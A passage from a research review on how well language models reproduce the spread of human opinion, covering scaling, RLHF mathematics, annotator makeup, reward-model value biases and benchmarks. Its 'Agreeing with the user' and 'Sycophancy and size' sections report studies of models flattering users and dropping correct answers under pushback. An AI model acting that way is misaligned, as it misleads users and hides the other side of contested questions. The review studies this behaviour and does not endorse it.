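
These changes are small and concern how people write rather than what they think. But the texts come from the people in question and the count is of potential authors, so the result fits the idea that models improve fastest at predicting populations who write a lot online. The pattern also doesn't hold for all rare material. In the models trained on DCLM, the gap in MMLU loss between the humanities and the sciences shrank from 21% to 12% over the same range of compute.

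Held and colleagues also varied model size and data separately. Adding parameters changed the gaps between national varieties much as adding compute did, while adding training text to a model of fixed size improved performance on all the varieties at about the same rate. If opinions follow the same pattern, two models trained with equal compute could differ in how unequally they serve populations, depending on whether the developer used the compute for more parameters or more text.

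### The forecast for Myanmar

Ziems and colleagues suggest that scale alone could bring the divergence close to zero "within a reasonable horizon". For Myanmar, they estimate that this would take as little as 83 times more compute. They divide the best model's divergence, 0.48, by the slope of the controlled trend, 0.25, and raise 10 to the result:

10^(0.48 / 0.25) = 83

This calculation assumes that the divergence itself falls by 0.25 whenever compute grows tenfold. But the scaling law that the study sets out relates the logarithm of the loss to the logarithm of compute. On those axes, a slope of −0.25 means that the loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.25, so a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.56. The two readings agree fairly well at first and then separate:

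| Compute, relative to the starting model | Divergence if it falls in a straight line | Divergence if it follows the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 83 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | −0.27 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | −0.52 | 0.05 |

A KL divergence can't be negative, so the straight line must stop fitting at some point, even if it describes the controlled models well. Under the power law, the divergence keeps falling but never reaches zero, and a third of it would remain after 83 times more compute.

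Even a perfect model would diverge from the survey results, because the survey covers only a sample of the group. If n people answer a question with k options, their answers diverge from the group's true shares by about (k − 1)/(2n) nats on average. For 30 people and four options, that is 0.05 nats. Under the power law, reducing the divergence from 0.48 to 0.05 takes about 8,500 times as much compute.

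The forecast also takes its slope from the controlled models but its starting point, 0.48, from the 35 larger ones. Some of the larger models have already had far more than 83 times the compute of any controlled model. Yi 1.5, for example, has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, over 7,000 times the largest controlled budget. On the straight line, this much extra compute would lower the divergence by 0.97. Since none of the 35 models got below 0.48, the largest controlled models would need a divergence of at least 1.45 for Yi to lie on the same line, and at least 4.4 for it to lie on the same power law. Both figures exceed 1.39 nats, the highest divergence a uniform guess on four options can have, even when everyone in a group gives the same answer.

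Very small models might do worse than a uniform guess if they put nearly all their probability on one letter, but then much of their early improvement could come from no longer doing this. Otherwise, either improvement slows well before Yi's scale, or Yi's training text is much less informative about Myanmar than DCLM is. None of these possibilities supports extending the line to zero.

Ziems and colleagues caution that their extrapolations are rough indications of size, not precise forecasts. They also note that Held has since predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2% from runs 300 times smaller. This result makes long extrapolations of average loss on ordinary text more credible, but the opinions of rural women in Myanmar contribute almost nothing to that average.

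### Where scale did not help

Predicting the share of a group that holds a view is in one respect easier than predicting one person's view, because individual quirks average out. Ziems and colleagues also tested predictions about individuals, which scale improved less reliably. The best of the larger models, Yi 1.5, used people's earlier answers to predict their 2019 answers with 65% accuracy. The researchers estimate that gaining another five percentage points would take more than 1,000 times the compute, and that accuracy would level off at 77% however much compute developers used.

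In the psychology experiments, where models had to predict a participant's next choice, they improved most on simple gambling tasks in which each option has its own fixed pattern of rewards. They did poorly when people relied on a personal attitude or a rule of thumb. In one study of risk aversion, a model's loss explained just 1% of the variation in its accuracy, so models with lower loss were not reliably more accurate. More compute made no difference to accuracy in another task, where the options' rewards were related and people could use what they learned from one to guess the others. Ziems and colleagues expect scale alone to bring little improvement on at least a third of the experiments.

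One possible explanation was that small models hadn't understood these tasks from the prompt. To check, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion on records of the experiments, then looked at five tasks on which scale had helped little. Larger models now did significantly better than smaller ones on one task, about how people trade present rewards against future ones. Ziems and colleagues conclude that the problem there had been a mismatch between the participants and the people in the training text. Size still made no significant difference on the other four tasks, including the study of risk aversion. The same training did produce gains with size on two comparison tasks, so it wasn't too weak to have an effect. But the largest model had only 14 times the parameters of the smallest, and a slow improvement could easily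 go unnoticed over that range.

### Training on surveys instead of more web text

If the main obstacle is what the training text contains, adding the right data should help more than adding compute. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, using 3,229 questions from Pew polls and the answers of 22 groups of Americans, such as Republicans, Hindus and people with incomes under $30,000. They fine-tuned four base models to reproduce each group's whole opinion distribution, with KL divergence as the loss. They tested the models on 500 Pew questions from OpinionQA that were held out of training, and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, a US poll run by a different institution. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real answer distributions.

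| Model | Pew, before | Pew, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Unlike Ziems and colleagues, Suh and colleagues report reference scores for uninformed and near-perfect predictions. On the Pew questions, a uniform guess differs from the full survey results by 0.178, and repeated random samples of the real respondents differ from them by 0.031. Before fine-tuning, the smallest Llama model closed 3% of the gap between these two scores, and the 70-billion-parameter model closed 27%. After fine-tuning on survey data, they closed 49% and 57%. The smallest model therefore did much better with survey data than a model ten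 times its size did without it. Fine-tuning also reduced the largest model's lead over the smallest from 0.035 to 0.012.

The comparison by size is loose because Llama 3 is a newer generation than Llama 2 and was trained on much more text. The comparison also depends on the prompt. The "before" figures come from prompts that include the group as the answer to an earlier question. With prompts instructing the model to answer as if it belonged to the group, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.209, the worst of the four and worse than a uniform guess.

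More survey data helped, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training data produced 72 to 78% of the improvement in the three smaller models. Suh and colleagues estimate from the trend that 25 times more data, or about 80,000 poll questions, would bring the Mistral model from 0.096 to 0.07. If the trend continued, reaching 0.031 would take more than 10,000 times the original data, which no polling organisation could supply.

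The gains were much more even across groups than those from scale. For each of the 22 groups, the smallest Llama model closed between 38 and 54% of the gap between its starting point and the human sampling error, probably because each group supplied the same number of examples. Predictions for age groups improved by about as much, even though the training data included no age groups. But when Suh and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model only on each group's most common answer, its distance on the Pew questions was 0.163, hardly better than with no fine-tuning.

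They also checked whether the models used the group's name or had just moved closer to Americans in general. If a model uses the name, its answers for postgraduates should fit real postgraduates better than its answers for people who left school early. The smallest Llama model showed this pattern only after fine-tuning, but it did so even for levels of education that were not in the training data. The earlier results call for caution because a model can get closer to a named group without using the name. Ziems and colleagues don't report a comparable test of whether their models' answers depend on the seven traits.

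### Predicting a group's views without sharing them

Even a model that predicts every group's opinions perfectly may give default answers that match none of them. The training examples in Suh and colleagues' study always name a group, so they don't specify what the model should answer when the prompt names no group. Default answers can differ widely from answers given for a particular group. By default, Durmus and colleagues' model almost never called sex between unmarried adults unacceptable, but it usually did when told to answer as a Russian.

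Under the mixture formula, a base model's default answer is a weighted average of its predictions for the groups that might be speaking. More training compute can improve the predictions without bringing the weights closer to the groups' shares of the population, because the weights depend on who tends to write text like the prompt.

For example, suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second support a policy, so overall support is 50%. A small model barely distinguishes the groups. It predicts 60% and 40% support and weights the groups equally, so its default answer is 50%. A larger model predicts both groups perfectly, but it has learned that five out of six texts resembling the prompt come from the first group, so its default answer is 5/6 × 80% + 1/6 × 20% = 70%. Compared with the small model, its error for each group falls from 20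 points to zero, but its default answer goes from matching overall support to overstating it by 20 points.

Held and colleagues have released the controlled models, so researchers could remove the seven traits from the prompts and test whether the default answers of the same 85 models approach those of any population as compute grows.

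## What models learn from the people who rate their answers

The 85 models that Held and colleagues released had learned only from text. The assistants most people use have also learned from ratings by another group of people, the annotators. The standard method works out which answer most annotators prefer and pushes the model to give it nearly every time, rather than in proportion to how many annotators prefer it. A model can therefore fit the annotators' judgments better while representing their range of opinion worse.

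### From comparisons to rewards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early assistant. Contractors wrote example answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors also ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers split each ranking into comparisons of two answers.

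These comparisons train a reward model, which is a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number for an answer. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the numbers, or rewards, to the annotators' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Only the gap between the two rewards matters. Solving for it gives

r_A − r_B = ln [P / (1 − P)]

If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. As in pretraining, training penalises the model for overestimating a majority as well as for missing one.

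At this stage the data still contain the 60/40 split, but you can't tell from them what caused it. Sixty people who always prefer A and 40 who always prefer B produce the same data as 100 people who can't decide and each pick A 60% of the time.

### From rewards to answers

In the last step, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the model in training the policy and the model it started from the reference. To stop the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference. Training then maximises

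average reward − β × KL(policy‖reference)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. For two answers A and B, the policy's odds of A over B are therefore the reference's odds multiplied by [P / (1 − P)]^(1/β).

Suppose A and B are the only possible answers, and the reference gives each 50% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds of A become (0.6 / 0.4)^10, or about 58 to 1, so the policy gives A 98% of the time. The table shows A's share for other values, also starting from 50%.

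| Annotators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The last column shows how a more accurate reward model can move the policy away from the annotators' distribution. If annotators split 60/40 in favor of A and a poor reward model estimates 51/49, the policy gives A 60% of the time, matching the annotators by luck. With a perfect reward model, the policy gives A 98% of the time.

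Dividing by β has the same effect as sampling at a low temperature, but it changes the model's own probabilities, so reading them directly doesn't recover the annotators' shares. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, which would turn a 60/40 split into odds of more than 600 million to one. Real training stops after a limited number of steps and may end well short of those odds. Still, this effect is one plausible reason text-davinci-003 gave over 99% of its probability to single options in Santurkar and colleagues' tests.

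A weak preference among annotators can't fully overturn a strong tendency from pretraining. If the reference model gives A a probability of only 1%, the same reward and β = 0.1 raise it to 37%, and the minority's answer stays ahead.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. The best-known method, direct preference optimization, has the same optimum, so the same calculation applies.

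However, the calculation describes annotators' preferences between answers, which may differ from their opinions. A conservative annotator can prefer a clear liberal answer to a muddled conservative one, or an answer that takes no side.

### Who the annotators are

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Nineteen of them answered a survey about themselves. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was over 64, and 89% had a university degree.

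Pairs of contractors agreed on 73% of comparisons. If the contractors split in the same ratio on every comparison, that ratio would be about 84 to 16, because 0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73. A 60/40 split would produce only 52% agreement. Screening does not seem to explain the figure. OpenAI had screened applicants partly for agreement with its own researchers, but a second group from the same companies, who took no screening test, agreed even more often, at 77%.

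Most comparisons were judged by only one contractor, to save money. The data therefore seldom show directly how divided people were about a particular pair, and the reward model has to estimate this from similar cases. In one test, the contractors were split into five groups and reward models were trained with one group left out. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The preferences carried over well to other contractors hired in the same way, but this is weak evidence about people who would never take such a job.

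Ouyang and colleagues also instructed the contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data. The researchers acknowledge that InstructGPT therefore reflects their own preferences as well as those of the contractors and the customers whose prompts they used.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, judge this kind of training by the standards of survey research, since it too collects and combines people's judgments. They find that current practice falls short in defining the population, combining the answers and ensuring that the questions measure what they are supposed to. Developers tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour, then filter out or merge disagreements. D'Alonzo and colleagues argue that this makes the process a form of content moderation as well.

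A developer could reply that it never meant its raters to represent the public, because people who know the right answer judge code or medical facts better than a random sample would. Expertise doesn't settle which rater is right when an answer depends on values, so this argument is much weaker there.

Outsiders can rarely check how a developer handled this. Collecting human preferences can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and as of 2026 nobody has released an open model with all its human preference data, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

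### When a model does the rating

Language models now often replace people as raters, as Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* Examples include the GPT model that judged some of Olmo 3's preference pairs and UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI feedback. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 UltraFeedback pairs with three reward models. Two general-purpose models matched the dataset's choices 73.0% and 74.6% of the time. The third, which scores safety, matched them only 45.2% of the time, slightly below chance. The labels evidently favour helpfulness over safety, although no annotator decided that they should.

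An AI rater works from written principles or a rubric, so the wording matters. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, searched for values that might lead an AI judge to reward flattery and chose 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, the versions trained on rubrics that emphasised the values inappropriately agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. The effect is modest, and the experiment used one small model and deliberately unfavourable values. But it shows how a developer's choice of words can change a model's behaviour without any change in public opinion, training text or human raters.

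### Do larger models predict disagreement better?

A model that had learned its annotators' views would be able to predict where they disagree. Ni and colleagues tested this by asking models of 8 to 671 billion parameters to predict what share of annotators would apply a label. They used five sets of human labels, covering hate speech, three types of emotion and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. They then checked whether larger models performed better in 30 combinations of dataset, prompt and reasoning method.

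| What the model had to predict | Combinations in which larger models did better |
|---|---|
| The majority's label | 87% |
| Which items annotators disagree about | 73% |
| The annotators' shares, on randomly chosen items | 70% |
| The annotators' shares, on closely divided items | 57% |

Model size helped most with the majority's view and least where opinion was closely divided. On the helpfulness ratings, which most resemble the data used to train assistants, larger models were better at recognising disputed answers in all six combinations, but in five of the six they were worse at stating how opinion split on the closely divided answers. Each combination has only five models, from different families, so the individual trends are weak evidence.

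The errors on closely divided items were also large. The minority on these items made up between a third and a half of annotators, so always guessing 50% would be wrong by at most 17 percentage points. Averaged over model sizes, the models' predictions were wrong by 19 to 29 points, depending on the dataset and method, and even the best model on each dataset was wrong by 16 to 18. The comparison is unfair to the models, because the constant guess depends on already knowing that these items are disputed. But the models apparently either didn't detect the disagreement or didn't use it in their predictions.

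Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which Olmo 3's chat version also had, seems to make models do even worse on the closely divided items. Models with long reasoning from such training beat their ordinary counterparts on these items in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which two DeepSeek models gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model assumed that everyone would apply the written guidelines the same way, while the other model took people's different backgrounds into account.

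There is less evidence on whether larger reward models track annotators more closely. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss than ones with 6 billion, but their training was unstable. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of InstructGPT, so the largest version learned from the same estimate of the contractors' preferences as the smallest. The ratings mattered more than size, since contractors preferred answers from InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion.

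### Values that survive the ratings

Developers build reward models from language models, which have already absorbed values from text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

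In tests of ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". The Llama and Gemma base models already differed in the same way.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma assistants, using the same data and settings. On a set of 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two families narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another source, more data reduced the gap, and roughly 100,000 comparisons largely closed it. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the others after 100,000.

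The gap may also grow with size. The researchers compared every Gemma 2 assistant with Llama 3 assistants of 1 to 70 billion parameters, for a total of 21 pairs, by measuring which words one model favours relative to the other. The contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model. This is suggestive, but the measure gives more weight to words the models are likely to produce, so a larger model that concentrates its answers on one preferred word would also widen the gap. The comparison also covers only assistants, not reward models trained at each size.

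If the trend holds for reward models, larger models would converge less toward the annotators' views. Two developers could hire the same people, ask them the same questions and still get models with different values. The training text would influence the result twice, through the reference model and through the rewards.

### Agreeing with the user

Assistants can also converge toward the views of the person reading the answer. Sycophancy means agreeing with users because of their stated beliefs. Suppose 60% of users support a policy, all of them say what they think, and a model agrees with every one. Across all conversations, its answers match its users' opinions exactly, but no user hears the other side. A survey of the answers it gives when users haven't stated their views would not detect this.

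Pretraining alone could produce some of a model's tendency to agree with users. Text that follows a stated opinion often comes from the same writer or from someone on the same side, so a model that predicts text well should continue by agreeing. Human ratings may also contribute. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that five assistants were sycophantic and that annotators were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views.

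In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) show that both explanations are right, but for different behaviours. They followed five families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from base model to finished assistant, using multiple-choice questions. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. Every base model moved toward the claim, and moved further when it came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. In the other, the model answered first and the user then objected without giving a reason. Base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained version abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did.

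Human raters have a fairly weak preference for agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the answers were in three datasets of human preferences.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers imagining themselves as the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
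| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement is also reasonable, because users are often right. But when a user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal conflict, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that people like flattery and so teach it to models.

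A weak preference can still have a strong effect on the model, however. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the HH-RLHF comparisons. If two answers were equally good in every other way and the reference model gave them equal probability, then with β = 0.1 the policy would produce the agreeable one 97% of the time. For Community Alignment, the figure would be 73%. Real answers differ in many ways at once, which dilutes the effect.

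### Sycophancy and size

Early studies suggested that sycophancy grows with scale. According to Yao and colleagues' review, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models already tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. Wei and colleagues reported in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) that models which had correctly rejected false statements tended to accept them once the user did. They also found that sycophancy in Google's PaLM models increased with size and again with instruction training. But OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy when one of the 2022 tests was repeated on them.

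On factual questions, the trend is now mostly the opposite. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put 42,000 questions to 14 open models and added a right or wrong opinion from the user. Larger models were less likely to give up a correct answer for the user's wrong one, but they were no better at correcting their own mistakes when the user suggested a wrong answer. None of the models was immune. When the user presented the wrong answer as a view shared with the model, writing "we think" instead of "I think", average accuracy fell to 28%, 29 points lower than with no opinion.

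Larger models may give the user's view as much weight as smaller ones do, even though they change fewer answers. Yao and colleagues distinguish how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose two models each favour the correct answer over the user's, one at odds of 3 to 1 and the other at 20 to 1, and the user's claim divides both odds by 5. The first model switches and the second doesn't, although the claim had the same influence on both. Larger models may resist mainly because they are more confident about the facts. They have no such advantage on a contested political question, and the recent size comparisons provide little evidence about that case.

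Other results are mixed:

- In *SyPS* (2026), a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was the least sensitive to social cues in the prompt, but models with 7 to 14 billion varied widely.
- *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy among small models that process images as well as text.
- *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) found that most of the models of this type that it tested became more sycophantic with size.
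- On hard mathematics problems with a wrong hint, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 followed the hint 8% of the time and the much weaker GPT-3.5 never did. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed hints in 24 to 32% of cases. Its explanation is that a model needs some skill to build a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (November 2026) reported a University of Cincinnati statement that AI companies had made substantial changes since its researchers got chatbots to accept obvious falsehoods by objecting repeatedly. But assistants increasingly receive information about the user before the conversation starts. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.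 A long analytical text in the same position slightly lowered it, so prompt length wasn't the cause.

### Keeping the disagreement

The simplest remedy would be a larger β. With β = 1 and a starting policy that gives both answers equally often, a 60/40 split among annotators stays 60/40. But this setting also preserves mistakes. If 10% of annotators overlook a false statement and prefer the answer that contains it, the policy will give that answer 10% of the time. A single reward doesn't distinguish errors from minority opinions, so sharpening removes both. Any better remedy needs data on which disagreements are worth keeping.

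Training a model on the share of annotators who chose each label, instead of the majority's label, retains some of that information. Ni and colleagues did this with ModernBERT and DeBERTa, which each have fewer than a billion parameters. ModernBERT did better than the best large model on closely divided items in four of the five datasets. Its error on the helpfulness ratings was 9 points, compared with 18 for the best large model. It did worse on hate speech, where its error was 25 points, compared with 17.

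The helpfulness result is less impressive than it looks, because on a random sample of those ratings, ModernBERT's predicted disagreement had almost no correlation with the real disagreement. The model had probably learned to predict a fairly even split for every item, which works well on a test where every item is disputed. On hate speech, small models did learn something about which posts divide people. DeBERTa's correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best large model. The method needs thousands of examples with several labels each, but preference datasets often have only one label per example.

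Another approach is to train several reward models, each representing part of the population. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a version of this. Suppose six of ten reward models score answer A above answer B, four do the reverse, and each is used to train its own policy. Picking a policy at random for each conversation then gives roughly a 60/40 split, even if each policy always gives the same answer. An answer that all ten reward models score low because of a factual error would disappear, which a larger β can't achieve.

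Ouyang and colleagues suggested that different groups could use models trained or prompted to represent them. Training separate models would divide the preference data among the groups, and Christian and colleagues found that a reward model trained on less preference data keeps more of its base model's values. Dividing 106,000 comparisons equally among eight groups would leave about 13,000 for each, the smallest amount they tested. Each group's model would then reflect the group less and its pretraining text more.

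## Knowing how opinions are spread and answering with the same spread

Preference training can make a model give the same answer nearly every time without removing what it learned from text about how people disagree. When asked how Americans split on a question, the same model may give fairly accurate percentages. In most tests, larger models give more accurate percentages. But the spread of their own answers doesn't reliably get closer to the spread among people, and in several comparisons the larger model matches it less well.

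### One poll question, two tasks

Suppose 55% of a country's adults support a new tax and 45% oppose it. In estimation, a model states these shares directly. In emulation, it answers as one adult many times over, and the researcher counts the answers. If nᵢ of n answers choose option i, the model's emulated distribution is

qᵢ = nᵢ / n

A model that estimates the split at 55% to 45% has an estimation error of zero. If it also answers "support" in all 100 simulated interviews, its emulated distribution is 100% to 0%, and its total variation distance from the poll is 0.45.

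These two results are compatible. Anyone guessing the answer of a randomly chosen adult does best by always saying "support", which is right 55% of the time. Guessing in the poll's proportions is right only 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time. Training that rewards the best single answer therefore favours repeating the majority's view, even in a model that has learned the split perfectly.

Good emulation doesn't prove knowledge either. A model that flipped a coin would be only 0.05 away from this poll.

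### The same poll for base and post-trained models

In August 2026, Grief-Albert and colleagues gave both tasks to three base models and the assistants built from them. They used 59 four-option questions on economic opinion from a 2019 Pew poll. The models answered for US adults in general and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, Protestants, upper-income people, very liberal people and very conservative people. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers.

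| Model | Parameters | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 7 billion | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

The base models were better at emulation in every pair, and the post-trained models were better at estimation in the two larger pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger assistant, had an estimation error of 0.142.

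A uniform guess scores 0.271, so the base models' emulation is good only by comparison. The base models beat the uniform guess in 11 of 21 combinations of model and group, but in 20 when measured by Wasserstein distance, so their errors mostly fell on options next to the right ones.

From the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model to the 32-billion-parameter one, estimation improved and emulation got worse in both versions. Two sizes of one family can't establish a trend, and the base models' decline in emulation is small. Outsiders can't check whether the pattern holds for the strongest models because, as Grief-Albert and colleagues point out, the leading companies don't release their base models.

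The researchers also measured how far apart the six groups were from one another. Base models shrank these differences to about 70% of their human size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. The order of the pairs, from closest to most distant, also matched the human order better in base models, with rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 in post-trained models. The 70% may be too high, because chance alone would put two groups with identical, evenly spread opinions about 0.1 apart if a model gave 100 answers for each.

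Too little variation in a model's answers can cause it to exaggerate the differences between groups. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, which gives about 60% and 40%, so the gap doubles from 10 points to 20. If the model always gives each group's most common answer, the gap becomes 100 points. But two groups with 75% and 60% support would then become identical, because both have a majority in favour.

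In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four post-trained models the demographic profiles of real respondents and asked for each person's answer. The models exaggerated the link between political views and confidence in banks. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence, but up to 67% in the models' answers.

They also asked the same models to give a probability for each option instead of one answer. The next table compares the two prompts on the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the quantity under the square root in Durmus and colleagues' distance formula.

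| Model | US survey, one answer | US survey, probabilities | World survey, one answer | World survey, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.056 | 0.023 | 0.232 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.072 | 0.016 | 0.293 | 0.046 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.090 | 0.011 | 0.382 | 0.046 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.274 | 0.037 |

Asking for probabilities brought every model closer to the human distribution. The larger Llama model was better than the smaller one at stating probabilities but worse at answering as individuals. The two models' different generations could explain part of this, and 85% of the smaller model's probability replies on the world survey were unusable. Sonnet, the more capable Claude model, did better than Haiku at individual answers. But with the one-answer prompt, the stronger model of each pair exaggerated group differences more on the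 typical question in both surveys.

### Forty-five models on one scale

The broadest evidence on size comes from *SimBench*, published in October 2025. It combines 20 datasets, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas, gambling choices and personality questionnaires, with participants from more than 130 countries. The researchers tested 45 models. Five are proprietary versions of undisclosed size, and the rest have between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters. Their score compares a model's distribution Q with the human one P and a uniform guess U:

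S = 100 × [1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U)]

A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. In practice, the researchers divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula is undefined when people's answers are exactly uniform.

On Pew's question about confidence in journalists, a uniform guess is 0.25 away from the real answers. The invented small model that put 23% on "a great deal" and 2% on "no confidence at all" is 0.15 away, so it would score 40. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8, and ten models scored below zero.

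| Family | Parameters | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.8 | −12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 11.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 12.3 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 13.3 | 27.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 2.6 | −21.4 |
| OLMo 2 | 13 billion | 13.8 | 9.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 15.9 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 4.1 | −0.2 |
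| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 1.2 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | not tested | 28.4 |

The researchers describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of parameters adds about the same number of points. The fit is loose, especially for base models. The Qwen2.5 base models gained 12 points between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, a sixfold increase, but only 4.5 more between 3 and 72 billion. The larger Llama base model scored lower than the smaller one. Post-trained models improved much more, though nearly 70% of the Qwen2.5 gain between 7 and 72 billion parameters came with the first doubling.

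Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 when it reasoned more, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.8 to 39.5. Telling the models to think step by step lowered GPT-4.1's score by 1.4 points and raised DeepSeek-V3's by 0.3. The researchers suggest that careful deliberation is a poor match for people who answer by rule of thumb.

### Agreement and disagreement among people

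The effect of post-training depended on how much people disagreed. The researchers compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and sorted the questions by the entropy of people's answers, where 1 means a completely even spread. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points where people mostly agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and above an entropy of about 0.8, post-training lowered scores. The correlation between entropy and the benefit was −0.94, but it was calculated from averages over groups of questions, which leave out most of the variation between individual questions.

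A model that gives one option a high probability would show this pattern, as long as it usually picks the majority's option. Suppose a post-trained model always assigns 85% probability to one side of a yes-or-no question. The table gives the total variation distance between its answers and people's answers when it favors the majority's side and when it favors the other.

| People's split | Majority's side | Minority's side | Uniform guess |
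|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
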